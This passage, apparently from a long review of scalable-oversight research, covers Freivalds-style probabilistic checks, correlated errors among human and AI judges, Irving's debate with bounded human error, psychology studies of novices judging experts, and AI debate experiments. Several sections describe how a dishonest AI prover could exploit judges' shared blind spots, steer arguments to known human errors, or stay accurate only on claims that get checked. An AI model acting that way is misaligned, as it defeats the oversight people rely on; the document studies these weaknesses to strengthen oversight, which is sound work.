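The review starts with an evidence score of 1. Each passed check multiplies the score by 1/*q̄*, and the reviewer accepts the claim when the score reaches 1/δ, which is 20 if δ is 5%. A failed check sets the score to zero and ends the review with a rejection.

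If the claim is false, the score can't grow on average, because the gain from passing never outweighs the risk of falling to zero. A score that is never negative and averages at most 1 has at most a 1/20 chance of ever reaching 20. This holds even if the AI adapts its answers during the review. Zhang and colleagues assume only that the bound on each check holds whatever happened before it, so the reviewer's mistakes don't have to be independent.

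For a true claim to pass, the AI must answer adequately in every round and the reviewer must carry out every check correctly. If these happen with probabilities of at least *a* and *c* in each round, the claim passes *n* checks with probability at least (*ac*)^*n*. This lower bound shrinks with every extra check. A review must therefore be long enough to meet the target for rejecting false claims and short enough to meet the target for accepting true ones, and sometimes no length meets both.

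Their example of a review that meets both targets uses a test that Rūsiņš Freivalds published in 1977. Suppose an AI system multiplies two large matrices (tables of numbers), *A* and *B*, and claims that the product is *C*. Multiplying them again would take about as much work as the AI did. With Freivalds' test, the reviewer picks a random list *t* of zeros and ones, multiplies it by *B* and then by *A*, and compares the result with *C* times *t*.

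For example, suppose the rows of *A* are (1, 2) and (3, 4), and the rows of *B* are (2, 0) and (1, 3). The rows of the true product are (4, 6) and (10, 12), but the AI's answer, *C*, has (10, 13) as its second row. With *t* = (0, 1), multiplying by *B* gives (0, 3), and multiplying that by *A* gives (6, 12). Multiplying *t* by *C* gives (6, 13), which exposes the error. The list (1, 1) exposes it too, while (1, 0) and (0, 0) don't.

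In general, at least half of all possible lists expose a wrong product. If an entry of *C* is wrong, switching the matching entry of *t* between 0 and 1 changes the mismatch, so it can't be zero both times. A wrong product therefore passes a check with probability at most ½, however large the matrices are. For 1,000-by-1,000 matrices, five checks take about 1/67 of the arithmetic needed to multiply them the ordinary way.

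Zhang and colleagues compare this check with direct multiplication for 20-by-20 matrices. Both methods use a calculator that makes no mistakes and allow the same amount of human effort. The targets are δ = 5% and γ = 10%.

| Review | Bound on accepting a wrong product | Guaranteed chance of accepting a right one |
|---|---|---|
| Multiply the matrices once | 6.2% | 93.8% |
| Five Freivalds checks | 3.3% | 91.1% |

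Only the five checks meet both targets. Four would leave the evidence score at about 15, short of the required 20, and six would lower the guaranteed chance of accepting a right product below 90%. But the comparison depends on the cognitive load assumed for each method, meaning how much a person must read and keep in mind. Zhang and colleagues use illustrative rather than measured values: 0.20 for direct multiplication and 0.010 to 0.014 for each small check. If direct multiplication had a load of 0.10, it would meet both targets and do better than the five checks on the second target.

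The result is much worse for their conference schedule. Ten sessions produce 100 requirements: one about availability for each session, plus one about rooms and one about speakers for each of the 45 pairs of sessions. If only one requirement fails, an organiser who is right 90% of the time has a 0.9% chance of finding it with a random check. Each pass therefore raises the evidence score by only about 0.9%, and the organiser needs 332 passes to reach a score of 20. The guaranteed chance that a good schedule passes all 332 checks is less than one in a quadrillion.

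The organiser might also want to follow up on suspicious answers. Zhang and colleagues allow this as long as a fixed share of rounds still use random checks from the full list, but they don't count any errors the follow-up questions catch. With random checks in one round out of five, the organiser would need 1,663 passes.

Rejecting the schedule after one failed check is harsh when the organiser makes so many mistakes. If those mistakes are independent, the organiser could go through the list once, repeating each doubtful comparison until "fine" answers lead by two or "conflict" answers lead by four. A good schedule would take about 250 comparisons and pass 98.5% of the time. But the organiser would lose the protection against an AI that makes the same comparison confusing every time.

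That protection also makes *c* hard to establish, because it has to hold after every possible answer from the AI, including a truthful answer laid out in a way that makes the check harder. Zhang and colleagues point out that a success rate averaged over people or tasks is not evidence for such a bound. They have not tested whether people can carry out the checks reliably.

Zhang and colleagues ran simulations in which one AI model reviewed another's answers, without the prescribed checks or the evidence score. On GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, Claude Haiku 4.5 accepted 67% of Claude Sonnet 4.6's correct initial answers and 15% of its wrong ones, counting only answers that Sonnet never changed. On the harder questions of Humanity's Last Exam, it accepted 25% of the correct answers and 32% of the wrong ones. They suggest that the reviewer may have lacked the knowledge to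 check the harder claims and challenged only what it partly understood. More rounds of such challenges wouldn't have made its verdicts useful.

### When judges share a mistake

A person who thinks a thicker beam is always stronger will misjudge every question where the material matters more than the thickness. This is a *systematic error*, a mistake a person repeats on the same kind of question, so asking the same person again does not remove it. Asking other people helps only if they don't make the same mistake.

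Suppose each of *K* judges is wrong with probability *p*, and let *r* be the correlation between any two judges' mistakes. It is 0 if they err independently and 1 if they always err together. The variance of the share of judges who are wrong, which measures how far that share swings from one question to the next, is

*p*(1 − *p*)/*K* × [1 + (*K* − 1)*r*].

If *r* is 0, the variance shrinks towards zero as the number of judges grows, so a wrong majority becomes very unlikely when *p* is below one half. If *r* is positive, the variance never falls below *p*(1 − *p*)*r*. By this measure, *K* judges are equivalent to only *K*/[1 + (*K* − 1)*r*] independent ones, and no panel is equivalent to more than 1/*r*.

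| Correlation between mistakes | Worth of 5 judges | Worth of 9 judges | Worth of 100 judges | Most that any panel is worth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | 9 | 100 | no limit |
| 0.1 | 3.6 | 5 | 9.2 | 10 |
| 0.3 | 2.3 | 2.6 | 3.3 | 3.3 |
| 0.5 | 1.7 | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2 |

Correlations this high do occur, at least among AI judges, as the title of *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) suggests.

Even a modest correlation between judges' mistakes can make a long, sound argument likely to fail. Suppose each judge still gets 95% of steps right, but each step has a 1% chance of fooling everybody. The correlation is then about 0.19. With five judges per step, a sound argument of 100 steps passes 34% of the time, compared with 89% when mistakes are independent. A thousand judges per step couldn't raise this above 37%, which is the chance that none of the 100 steps fools everybody.

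Those numbers are based on the assumption that confusing steps turn up by chance. A dishonest prover can put its one false step where all the judges have the same blind spot, and every judge will approve it. A rare mistake that judges share can therefore damage soundness much more than a common mistake that they make independently.

### What a jury can fix

The usual argument for juries comes from the Marquis de Condorcet, an eighteenth-century French mathematician. *A latent dimension of Condorcet's jury theorem for multiple AI advisers* (2026) gives the modern form of his theorem: if advisers are independent and each is right more often than chance, the chance that their combined answer is right approaches 100% as the panel grows.

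The same arithmetic makes a larger jury less reliable on a question that misleads most people. If each juror has a 60% chance of being wrong, the majority of a five-person jury is wrong 68% of the time, and the majority of a 101-person jury is wrong 98% of the time. The larger jury's verdict would also make the wrong answer look better supported.

Konstantinos Voudouris, a cognitive scientist at the UK AI Security Institute, argues in *What Happens When They're Smarter Than Us?* (2026) that debaters can steer an argument towards a judge's blind spots, and proposes juries of people as a partial remedy. Juries help when the jurors' errors are fairly uncorrelated, but can amplify a bias that the jurors share. Voudouris, Kristin Witte and Elif Akata address this kind of exploitation in *Judge Hacking in Recursive Debate Protocols* (June 2026).

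Some biases are probably too common for jury selection to remove. Jurors of different ages and occupations may all be impressed by jargon, for example. Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026), in *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, found that rhetorical tricks moved people's verdicts towards the side that used them, whether or not it was right.

Experts have blind spots too, and shared training can make them worse. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* gives the example of nineteenth-century physicists, who widely accepted the luminiferous aether, a medium supposed to carry light waves, despite a lack of evidence. A jury of a hundred such physicists would have done no better than a jury of five. Experiments and a new theory changed their minds.

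Juries therefore work best when their members would be wrong for different reasons. For the footbridge, a structural engineer, a welder and someone who has maintained old bridges make a better panel than three engineers who took the same course. But few people can judge questions at the edge of a field, and those who can have often learned from the same teachers and books.

### Assuming that mistakes are rare

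Irving describes debate as a fast way to evaluate an enormous computation that consults people. Someone with unlimited time could follow every branch instead, but systematic bias in people's answers could still make the result wrong. His example is using AI to automate safety research, where people like to be optimistic about new safety schemes.

Asking different questions can help avoid a bias. A client who always misjudges the strength of beams by their thickness could compare photographs of load tests instead. But the procedure has to include such alternatives, and its designer may not know which ones the judge needs.

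In May 2025 Irving proposed a way to handle mistakes without knowing where they are. He assumes only that people are wrong on at most a fraction ε of questions drawn from some distribution, which specifies how likely each question is. Bob, who argues against Alice's claim, may choose any set of questions with total probability at most ε and replace the judge's answers to them with whatever answers he likes.

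If a false claim looks true only because of people's mistakes, Bob can overwrite the mistaken answers. If the claim is true, Alice needs an argument that still holds whatever Bob is allowed to overwrite. If both have unlimited computing power, she can win exactly when such an argument exists. Chen and colleagues' robust computations met a similar condition, but in their case a dishonest prover gave the wrong answers.

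This rule makes a conclusion that rests on a large majority much easier to defend than a long deduction. Suppose the distribution covers 10,000 equally likely questions and ε is 0.1%, so Bob may overwrite ten answers. Ten changes make no difference if Alice argues that two thirds of 10,000 papers support her, but a single change defeats her if her argument needs all 10,000 steps to be right.

Bob's set of questions could be far too large to write down, so Irving would save a copy of Bob, called Cliff, before the debate starts. Whenever the debate needs a human answer, the verifier asks Cliff whether to reject it, then resets him so that he can't adapt to the debate's questions. The verifier also tests Cliff on random questions to make sure that he doesn't reject too many. Cliff must have worked out in advance which answers he would want to reject, which could be very hard. Irving isn't sure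 how to build up Cliff's choices gradually instead.

### Which questions are the rare ones?

The assumption also depends on which questions ε is measured on. People's error rate on the questions they normally meet could be very different from their error rate on the questions trained debaters bring them. Suppose there are a million kinds of ordinary question, all equally common, and people are wrong on 1,000 of them. Their ordinary error rate is only 0.1%, but a debater who has learned where the mistakes are could steer every dispute to one of those 1,000, and the judge would then be wrong almost every time.

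Measuring Bob's allowance on ordinary questions causes the opposite problem, which is that he could defeat Alice even when she is right. An ε of 0.1% lets him overwrite the answers to 1,000 kinds of question, and Alice's whole argument may use fewer than that. An objection raised in the discussion of the proposal uses the example of an oracle that knows which computer programs eventually stop. If Alice has no proof about a program, she has to rely on the oracle's answers about it, but these are such a small fraction of all possible answers that Bob can overwrite every one.

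Measuring ε on the questions from debates keeps Bob's allowance in proportion, and developers can identify those questions by watching the trained debaters. But this assumes that people are right about nearly all the questions a much stronger reasoner chooses to ask them. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* lists finding protocols that reduce the effect of systematic human error as an open problem.

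Wei Dai, commenting on the proposal, asked how anyone could measure ε. An experiment would have to compare people's answers with the correct ones, which nobody knows for many of the questions that matter.

Irving replied that more resources sometimes produce better answers. A team of experts with plenty of time could re-examine a sample of questions, and the rate at which they overturn the original answers would give some idea of ε. This would catch carelessness and missing knowledge, but not mistakes that the experts also make. Irving also suggested raising ε until the protocol stops making progress on useful tasks, then lowering it slightly. He admitted that this "isn't amazing". It finds roughly the largest ε at which the protocol is still useful, which may be smaller than the fraction of questions that people get wrong.

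### Mistakes that reviewers don't catch

Errors can collect where the judge is weakest even if nobody intends to exploit the judge. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* argues that training an AI system on human approval makes its work look correct to human reviewers. The training removes only the mistakes that reviewers notice.

Suppose an AI system makes 100 mistakes, 90 obvious and ten subtle, and reviewers catch 99% of the obvious ones and 20% of the subtle ones. They catch about 91 in all. If training then removes every mistake they caught, about nine are left, eight of them subtle. If the reviewers checked the work again, they would catch only about 28% of those. The work has improved and the reviewers are as good as before, but their earlier 91% catch rate is no longer a good guide to how many of the remaining mistakes they would catch.

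The paper adds that AI systems may make mistakes that human reviewers have no practice spotting. One example is a research agent that names a test file "scheming_test.py", which reveals the test's purpose to the model being tested. A reviewer can see the problem at once when someone points it out, but may not think to check file names because a human researcher is unlikely to make this mistake.

A second AI system may miss the same mistakes as the first. According to the paper, AI-generated research is likely to be more correlated than human research because the systems share training data, methods and often weights (the numbers that training adjusts). Agreement among ten agents may therefore provide little more evidence than one agent's answer.

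The same selection affects measurements of ε. If developers measure it before training the debaters, they learn how often people are wrong about questions that nobody has yet picked to exploit their mistakes. They would need to measure it again as the debaters improve, using independent methods to find the right answers.

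## What non-experts ask and what they miss

The measured error rates come from people answering questions someone else chose. A client alone with an engineer also has to think of the questions. The novice claim is that a person without expertise can do both. Psychologists have tested parts of this claim for decades, mostly on students, referees and mock jurors.

### Knowing enough to ask

At a computing seminar for beginners, two psychologists noticed that the beginners asked few questions, while experienced programmers asked so many that they dominated the discussion. Miyake and Norman (1978), in *To Ask a Question, One Must Know Enough to Know What Is Not Known*, proposed that people ask most when material lies just beyond what they already know. They tested this on 60 undergraduates who knew nothing about computers or text editors. Half first spent 25 to 50 minutes learning three commands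 of one editor. Everyone then read a manual for a different editor, NED, a sentence or two at a time, and spoke every thought and question aloud. In both the trained and untrained groups, 15 students got an easy manual in plain language and 15 got a hard one written for experienced readers.

| Average number of questions | Easy manual | Hard manual |
|---|---|---|
| Novices | 20.9 | 16.2 |
| Students with brief training | 6.5 | 19.1 |

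Training cut the number of questions about the easy manual by two thirds, but not the number about the hard one. Novices asked fewer questions about the hard manual than about the easy one, although they presumably understood less of it. Miyake and Norman concluded that these novices "did not know what they should ask".

The numbers support a weaker conclusion than that. The novices still asked an average of 16.2 questions about the hard manual, and the gap between that and 19.1 is small compared with the differences between students in the same group. The gap became statistically significant only after an adjustment for how talkative each student had been in an earlier task, in which the novices with the hard manual happened to ask the most. Miyake and Norman also counted questions, such as "Is NED a person?", without assessing how useful the answers would have been. A client can easily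 ask sixteen questions like that about a bridge without learning anything that would reveal a fault.

Knowledge also affects how specific a question is. In Van der Meij's *Question asking*, fifth graders had to work out the meanings of words. When they had to make up their own questions, those with little prior knowledge asked fewer specific questions and more global ones. A global question such as "Is the bridge safe?" lets the engineer decide what to talk about.

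### What students ask a tutor

Students sometimes stay silent in class because they would lose face in front of everyone else if they asked a bad question. To study how students ask questions without an audience, Graesser and Person (1994), in *Question Asking During Tutoring*, analysed 44 sessions in which graduate students tutored 27 undergraduates in research methods, and 22 sessions in which high-school students tutored 13 seventh graders in algebra. The undergraduates asked about 21 questions an hour and the seventh graders about 32, whereas the average student in a classroom asks one question every nine hours.

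Most of these questions were shallow. On a five-level scale of depth, 70% were at the lowest level, which covers terms, specific facts and requests to clarify what the tutor had just said. Only 1% were at the highest level, which includes analysing and evaluating ideas. In the first half of the course, undergraduates with lower exam scores asked more questions (a correlation of −0.56), but a larger share of the higher-scoring students' questions were "why", "how" and "what if" questions. These correlations are rough because there were only 27 students.

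More than half of the students' questions checked that student and tutor understood each other. Of those, 89% asked the tutor to confirm something the student believed, and 3% tested what the tutor knew. This shows that people tend to seek confirmation of their own beliefs when they talk to someone who knows more, a habit that a client who wants to check an engineer has to break. The students may have been able to test their tutors, but they had no reason to doubt them.

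Questions like "Do you understand?" and "Are you following?" made up 35% of everything tutors asked. Person, Graesser and colleagues (1994), in *Inferring what the student knows in one-to-one tutoring*, found that students' replies to these questions were very misleading about how much the students had understood. A verifier therefore shouldn't treat a judge's "yes, I follow" as a judgement that a step is sound.

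### Blocks on inclined planes

Novices may also group things that don't belong together, then assume that one check covers them all. In *Categorization and Representation of Physics Problems by Experts and Novices*, Chi, Feltovich and Glaser (1981) asked eight doctoral students in physics and eight undergraduates who had just finished a mechanics course to sort 24 mechanics problems by how they would solve them. Both groups made about eight or nine piles, but the undergraduates sorted by what they could see, into piles such as "blocks on inclined planes" and "rotational things". The doctoral students sorted by physical principle, such as the conservation of energy, and took longer (45 seconds per problem, compared with 30).

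For a second study, Chi and colleagues wrote problems whose wording suggested a different principle from the one needed to solve them. Two of these problems mentioned energy but depended on the conservation of momentum. A novice grouped both under "Conservation of Energy". A dishonest engineer could exploit this reliance on wording by choosing which terms to use, since a client who hears "fatigue" will ask the questions they associate with fatigue.

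When eight novices and eight experts circled the words that helped them decide how hard a problem was, the experts' words were nearly always a subset of the novices'. The novices had noticed the words that mattered but couldn't distinguish them from the many irrelevant ones they also circled.

These samples were tiny, and the second study had only one person at each level of skill. Hardiman, Dufresne and Mestre, in *The relation between problem categorization and problem solving among experts and novices*, later found that superficial resemblance also misled experts, and that novices could reason from principles too. Mason and Singh, in *Categorization of Mechanics Problems by Students in Large Introductory Physics Courses*, repeated the sorting task with whole classes and, in contrast to the 1981 results, found that expertise varied widely among beginners. Someone who has taken one physics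 course may therefore judge some questions about a bridge quite well, but neither they nor the engineer can easily tell in advance which ones.

### Zippers and snow

People don't ask about what they think they already understand. In 2002 the psychologists Leonid Rozenblit and Frank Keil reported that people greatly overestimate how well they can explain everyday objects, which they called the *illusion of explanatory depth*. Their first study had 16 graduate students at Yale. *Understanding, fast and shallow* describes how participants rated their understanding of 48 things, such as zippers and can openers, on a seven-point scale. They then wrote a step-by-step explanation of how four of the things work, answered a question that required knowing the mechanism, read an expert's explanation, and rated themselves again. Their ratings fell once they had tried to explain. People overestimated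 their grasp of mechanisms more than their knowledge of capital cities, film plots or how to cook pasta. Later studies found the illusion in experts too.

Having the client explain how the bridge stands up before questioning the engineer may make them more cautious, which is useful, but may not lead them to the question about resonance. The exercise is meant to show the client what they don't know so that they can ask about it, but much of its effect may be a general loss of confidence. *Broad effects of shallow understanding* (Meyers et al., 2023) reports three preregistered studies in which explaining one thing lowered people's ratings of their knowledge about unrelated things. After trying to explain how a zipper works, for example, people said they knew less about how snow forms.

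Easy access to answers could make the illusion of understanding worse. *Illusions of Understanding in the Sciences* suggests that people partly confuse what they know with what they could get from a search engine or an AI system, and that they may mistake a shallow explanation for a deep one if they trust its source.

### Reading a short proof

If the whole argument is on one page, the client no longer has to think of questions. In *Expert and Novice Approaches to Reading Mathematical Proofs*, Inglis and Alcock (2012) recorded the eye movements of 12 research mathematicians and 18 first-year mathematics students as they judged whether each of six short arguments was a valid proof. Three arguments contained clear mistakes, and the validity of the other three was debatable.

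| Argument | Mathematicians who accepted it (of 12) | Students who accepted it (of 18) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (clear mistake) | 0 | 9 |
| 4 (clear mistake) | 0 | 11 |
| 6 (clear mistake) | 0 | 8 |
| 2 (disputable) | 7 | 11 |
| 3 (disputable) | 5 | 4 |
| 5 (disputable) | 6 | 11 |

The students accepted the clearly flawed arguments in 28 of 54 cases, about as often as if they had guessed. They had good school grades in mathematics and had completed two semesters of courses with proofs, which was enough background to spot the mistakes. Argument 4 was supposed to show that if *n*² is divisible by 3, then so is *n*, but its second line assumes the conclusion by stating that *n* = 3*m*. Anyone who asked "How do we know that?" about that line would have found the problem.

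Argument 6 was presented as a proof that infinitely many prime numbers leave a remainder of 1 when divided by 4. It relied on the statement that every number leaving a remainder of 1 has a prime factor that also does. The number 21 is a counterexample, because 21 = 4 × 5 + 1, while its prime factors, 3 and 7, both leave a remainder of 3. Checking this takes only simple arithmetic, but someone has to think of trying 21 first.

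The students took about as long as the mathematicians, but they spent 55% of their reading time on formulas, compared with 45% for the mathematicians, who looked more at the words between formulas. The mathematicians also looked back and forth between consecutive lines more often. Inglis and Alcock think the mathematicians were working out the unstated reason why each line follows from earlier ones. The same extra question arises at every split in a decomposition tree, and Ought's judges failed to ask it about the film review.

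Counting correct verdicts may even overstate how well students judge proofs. *How do mathematicians determine if an argument is a valid proof?* (Weber, 2008) describes an earlier study in which 13 mathematics students read a flawed proof. Six rejected it, but only two had a legitimate mathematical reason. Someone who rejects a flawed argument for an invalid reason will probably reject sound arguments too.

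### Where mathematicians disagree

The mathematicians caught every clear mistake, but their verdicts on the other three arguments split 18 for and 18 against. Some objections were about style, but others were more substantial. For example, one mathematician worried that Argument 5, about the integral of 1/*x*, left out its definitions of the logarithm and the exponential function, so nobody could tell whether it was circular.

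Weber had found milder disagreement when eight mathematicians thought aloud about arguments in number theory, which none of them specialised in. Four of the arguments were the same as Inglis and Alcock's first four. All eight mathematicians agreed on two of these, and one or two dissented on each of the other two. Weber also observed that they sometimes accepted a step after trying a few examples, without deriving it formally.

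This suggests that "Is this step valid?" doesn't always have one expert answer, which matters for any procedure that treats human judgement as an oracle. But the disagreement has limits. In *On mathematicians' disagreements on what constitutes a proof*, Weber and Czocher (2019) asked 94 mathematicians about five arguments. Davies, Alcock and Jones (2021) report that 62% accepted a computer-assisted proof and 39% a purely visual one, but more than 98% agreed about each of the other three. The mathematicians knew that the first two were unusual and that colleagues might see them differently. A verifier could avoid many such disputes by asking whether a step follows from stated definitions instead of whether the whole argument counts as a proof.

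### Errors planted for referees

Expertise helps less when a document is long and the mistakes could be anywhere. In a study published in 1998, Fiona Godlee, Catharine Gale and Christopher Martyn took a paper that the *British Medical Journal* was about to publish, inserted eight weaknesses in its design, analysis and interpretation, and sent it to 420 potential reviewers. The 221 who replied typically commented on two of the eight. Nobody found more than five, and 16% found none. Hiding the authors' names from reviewers, or asking reviewers to sign their reports, made no difference to how many weaknesses they found.

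In a study published in 2008, Sara Schroter and colleagues randomly assigned 607 of the journal's reviewers to a workshop, a self-taught course or no training, and sent them three papers, each with nine major errors. Reviewers found an average of 2.58 major errors in the first paper, 2.71 in the second and 3.0 in the third, and the training had little effect. The error they found most often was a biased method of assigning patients to treatments, but fewer than 40% of the reviewers who didn't recommend rejection mentioned it.

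A reviewer who finds 2.58 of nine errors has, on average, about a 29% chance of catching any given one. At least one of three such reviewers would catch a given error about 64% of the time if their misses were independent, and less often if they tended to miss the same errors.

These studies strengthen Wentworth's side of his argument with Christiano about reviewing, because the reviewers were qualified and still missed most of the errors. But the reviewers were unpaid, they were judging whether to publish rather than trying to find every error, and they couldn't ask the authors questions. Finding two serious errors is also enough to reject a paper, but the same detection rate would be disastrous if a paper had a single, fatal error.

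### Choosing between two experts

Few people try to check everything themselves. In *The Feasibility of Folk Science*, Keil (2010) accepts that lay understanding is coarse and full of gaps. But he argues that scientists aren't so different, and that science works anyway because scientists learn to use what other people understand. Laypeople can do the same if they can tell whom to rely on.

The philosopher Alvin Goldman analysed this task in 2001 as the *novice/two-expert problem*. Two putative experts disagree, and a novice who can't assess the subject directly has to decide which of them to believe. Goldman identified five kinds of evidence the novice might use:

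- the arguments each expert gives, including replies to the other
- whether additional experts agree with one side
- what people who assess experts say about them, for example through qualifications
- the experts' interests and biases
- the experts' track records

Only the arguments bear on the claim itself. The rest help a client decide whether to trust an engineer but don't show whether the beam is thick enough. Goldman thought novices would often struggle with the arguments because the arguments depend on premises that only specialists can judge. The novice can still watch who answers whose objections, as the amateur at the Go match does, but a quick, smooth reply may show only that the speaker debates well.

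Goldman was more hopeful about track records, because a statement a novice can't check today may be easy to check later. A novice can't calculate when the next solar eclipse will occur, but can look at the sky on the day an astronomer predicts. Similarly, a client can use a load test to check an engineer's forecast of how far the deck will sag. But a strategic prover could be accurate about everything the client will eventually check and lie about the rest.

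The client has fewer ways to judge a prover that is stronger than every human expert. Agreement from human experts adds little, and no human is well placed to certify the prover's competence. Other AI systems could provide both kinds of evidence, but the client would then have to decide whether to trust those systems. The client can still consider the prover's arguments, whatever they know about its aims, and its record on claims that someone has checked.

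### Jurors and flawed science

Courts put novices in roughly the position Goldman describes, but give them help. In *Daubert v. Merrell Dow Pharmaceuticals* (1993), the US Supreme Court listed vigorous cross-examination and contrary evidence among the proper ways to attack shaky expert testimony. Margaret Bull Kovera, Bradley McAuliff and their colleagues have tested how well these methods work.

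Without help, jurors notice few of the flaws in a study. McAuliff, Kovera and Gabriella Nuñez (2009) had 248 people eligible for jury service read about a simulated trial for child sexual abuse, in which an expert for the defence described a study of witness memory. Each person read about either a valid study or one with one of three flaws: no control group, a confound (a second difference between the groups that could explain the result), or an experimenter who could have biased the outcome. Only the missing control group lowered people's ratings of the evidence.

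The evidence on cross-examination is mixed. In a 1999 experiment with a simulated sexual harassment trial, Kovera, McAuliff and Kellye Hebert found that questions highlighting the flaws in an expert's research didn't make mock jurors any better at telling good research from bad. In 2015 Jacqueline Austin and Kovera reported that a scientifically informed cross-examination did teach jurors about a missing control group. Jurors were already best at noticing this flaw, and it's easy to explain that without a comparison, nobody knows what would have happened anyway.

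Levett and Kovera (2008) varied the quality of a defence expert's research and whether a prosecution expert criticised it. The opposing expert made jurors more sceptical of expert testimony whether or not the defence expert's research was sound. In the terms used for interactive proofs, the opponent improved soundness but reduced completeness. If a judge responds to every objection by trusting both sides less, a dishonest opponent can easily defeat true claims.

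### People who can only talk like experts

Questioning can also fail to reveal whether someone has the skill they appear to have. Harry Collins, a sociologist at Cardiff University, spent decades among physicists who study gravitational waves, without doing the physics himself. In a test published in 2006, he and a gravitational-wave physicist each answered seven questions that another physicist had written. Nine researchers in the field compared the two sets of answers and tried to pick out the physicist. Seven couldn't tell, and the other two chose Collins.

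Collins calls this ability to speak a field's language without practising it *interactional expertise*. He and his colleagues found something similar with colour vision. Judges with normal colour vision questioned people by text and usually failed to identify colour-blind people who pretended to have normal vision. Colour-blind people have heard others talk about colours all their lives. When people with normal vision pretended to be colour-blind, colour-blind judges usually caught them.

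The test with the physicists had only one impostor and nine judges, but the judges were experts. A client would presumably find it even harder to recognise a fluent impostor, and language models learn from enormous amounts of expert writing. However, Collins passed by giving good answers, so a client who used them to check a claim about gravitational waves would not have been misled. His test is a problem for people who infer from a conversation that someone can build a detector or design a bridge, but much less of one for people who check each answer separately.

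### Better judges than authors

The best evidence for the novice claim comes from studies of how people argue. In 2011 the cognitive scientists Hugo Mercier and Dan Sperber proposed that human reasoning evolved mainly to persuade others with arguments and to evaluate the arguments others make. On this view, people are lazy and biased when they justify their own opinions, but fairly demanding when someone else tries to convince them.

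Emmanuel Trouche, Petter Johansson, Lars Hall and Mercier tested this in 2016. Participants solved reasoning problems and explained their answers, then assessed explanations presented as other people's, one of which was really their own. Among those who didn't notice, more than half rejected the argument they had given a few minutes earlier. They were more likely to reject it if their answer had been wrong.

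Discussion can also lead people to answers that few of them find alone. In a puzzle by Peter Wason, four cards show A, K, 4 and 7, and each has a letter on one side and a number on the other. The task is to pick the cards that must be turned over to test the rule that a card with a vowel has an even number on its other side. Most people pick A and 4, but the answer is A and 7, because a vowel behind the 7 would break the rule and nothing behind the 4 could. David Moshman and Molly Geil (1998) found that 9% of students solved a version of this puzzle alone, while 75% of groups of five or six did. If each student had a 9% chance of solving it alone, only about 43% of groups of six would include someone who could, so some groups must have worked it out together.

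People who can't find an answer can therefore often recognise it, which is what a judge needs to do. But the Wason puzzle, like a completed Sudoku, includes everything needed to check the answer, so someone who hears the argument for turning over the 7 doesn't need to know anything about cards. The physics debates that Barnes and Christiano ran were much harder to judge, because the arguments for right and wrong answers looked alike to people who didn't know physics.

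### Which gaps can help close?

A person can miss a flaw by not looking in the right place, or by looking at it without recognizing it as a flaw. Telling the person where to look shows which of these happened. Students who accepted Argument 6 would probably change their minds if asked, "What about 21?" In debate, an opponent provides this kind of help by choosing the question.

Sometimes a prompt can improve people's judgment without giving them new information. Weber describes a study by Annie and John Selden in which eight undergraduates first judged four short proofs no better than chance, then improved as the interviewer's questions made them reflect. Mark Hodds, Alcock and Inglis reported in 2014 that students understood proofs better after brief training in explaining each line to themselves. But they measured comprehension, and the medical reviewers' experience suggests that training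 people to find errors is harder.

Pointing doesn't help when the judge lacks the knowledge to assess what they see. The mathematician who objected to Argument 5 identified a specific problem, that the proof might be circular depending on how it defined the logarithm. A client could repeat that objection word for word and still not know whether it was fatal. Half of the mathematicians accepted the proof anyway. An opponent could try to break the objection into smaller questions, but some of them would be about what mathematicians normally take for granted, which people learn over years in the field. If the judge can't learn that in the time available, someone else has to judge those questions.

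None of these studies included a respondent more capable than the best human experts. The tutors were students, the witnesses were actors or characters in a transcript, and the manuals and proofs couldn't adapt to the reader. A much stronger reasoner could explain each step more clearly than any tutor and suggest the question that would expose its own mistakes. It could also learn which words make novices misclassify a problem. Human experts are poor stand-ins for a reasoner that could do either, so researchers have begun to test people with AI advocates instead.

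## Experiments with people who question or judge stronger reasoners

Experimenters can score a judge's verdict only if they know the right answer. Nobody would know the answer if the claim came from a reasoner more capable than every human expert, so researchers use questions with known answers and put the judge at some disadvantage. They call this design *sandwiching* because the AI system's ability lies between the judge's and that of the experts who supply the answers.

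### How researchers create a gap

The easiest way to give debaters an advantage over the judge is to hide information from the judge. Many experiments use QuALITY, a set of reading-comprehension questions about long stories. The debaters read the story and quote from it, while the judge sees only the quotations, just as Ought's judges never saw the film review. This gives the debaters more information but no greater ability to reason. The judge will probably understand the decisive passage once someone quotes it, whereas a client may be unable to follow an engineer's calculation even with every page of it.

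Other researchers pick subjects the judge knows little about, such as surgery or contract law. This puts the judge closer to the client's position, but the AI is no stronger than the specialists who wrote the answers, and one or two facts may be enough to settle a question.

A weaker AI model can also stand in for the human judge. The judge can then be weaker in reasoning as well as knowledge, and the experiments are cheap to run. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) reports 507 judgements from people and more than 75,000 from AI models. But small models have weaknesses that people may not share. One judge in the study, Gemma-3-4B, was right 68% of the time when the argument for the true answer came first and 27% of the time when it came second. An AI judge may also miss the same errors as the debaters.

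### Debates about hidden stories

In 2022, Alicia Parrish and colleagues gave people short arguments for competing answers to QuALITY questions and found that neither one nor two turns of argument significantly improved their accuracy. In *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (2023), Michael, Mahdi and colleagues hid the story completely from the judges and hired skilled debaters, some from New York University's debate team. Judges were right 84% of the time after a debate and 74% of the time after a consultancy, in which they questioned a single expert who had a 50% chance of defending the wrong answer.

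Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024), in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, replaced the human debaters with language models. Human judges were right 88% of the time, compared with 60% for people who answered without help, and weaker AI judges improved from 48% to 76%. Judges were more accurate when the debaters were more persuasive. This suggests that persuasive skill helped the side arguing for the correct answer more than the other side, at least when both could quote the same story.

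*On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (Kenton, Siegel and colleagues, 2024) extended the comparison to mathematics, programming, logic and images, using only AI judges. Debate beat consultancy on every task when the consultant was randomly assigned a side. But when the judge had the same information as the debaters, debate didn't consistently beat letting the judge answer alone. Some of debate's early success may therefore have come from debaters showing judges the right passage rather than helping them assess an argument.

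### Why the lone advocate does worse

Consultancy is the closest of these set-ups to a client questioning an engineer, since there is one advocate and the judge chooses what to ask. Suppose half the consultants defend the right answer and half the wrong one. Let *a* be the share of judges who end up agreeing with a consultant who is right, and *b* the share who end up agreeing with one who is wrong. Then

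accuracy = ½*a* + ½(1 − *b*) = ½ + (*a* − *b*)/2.

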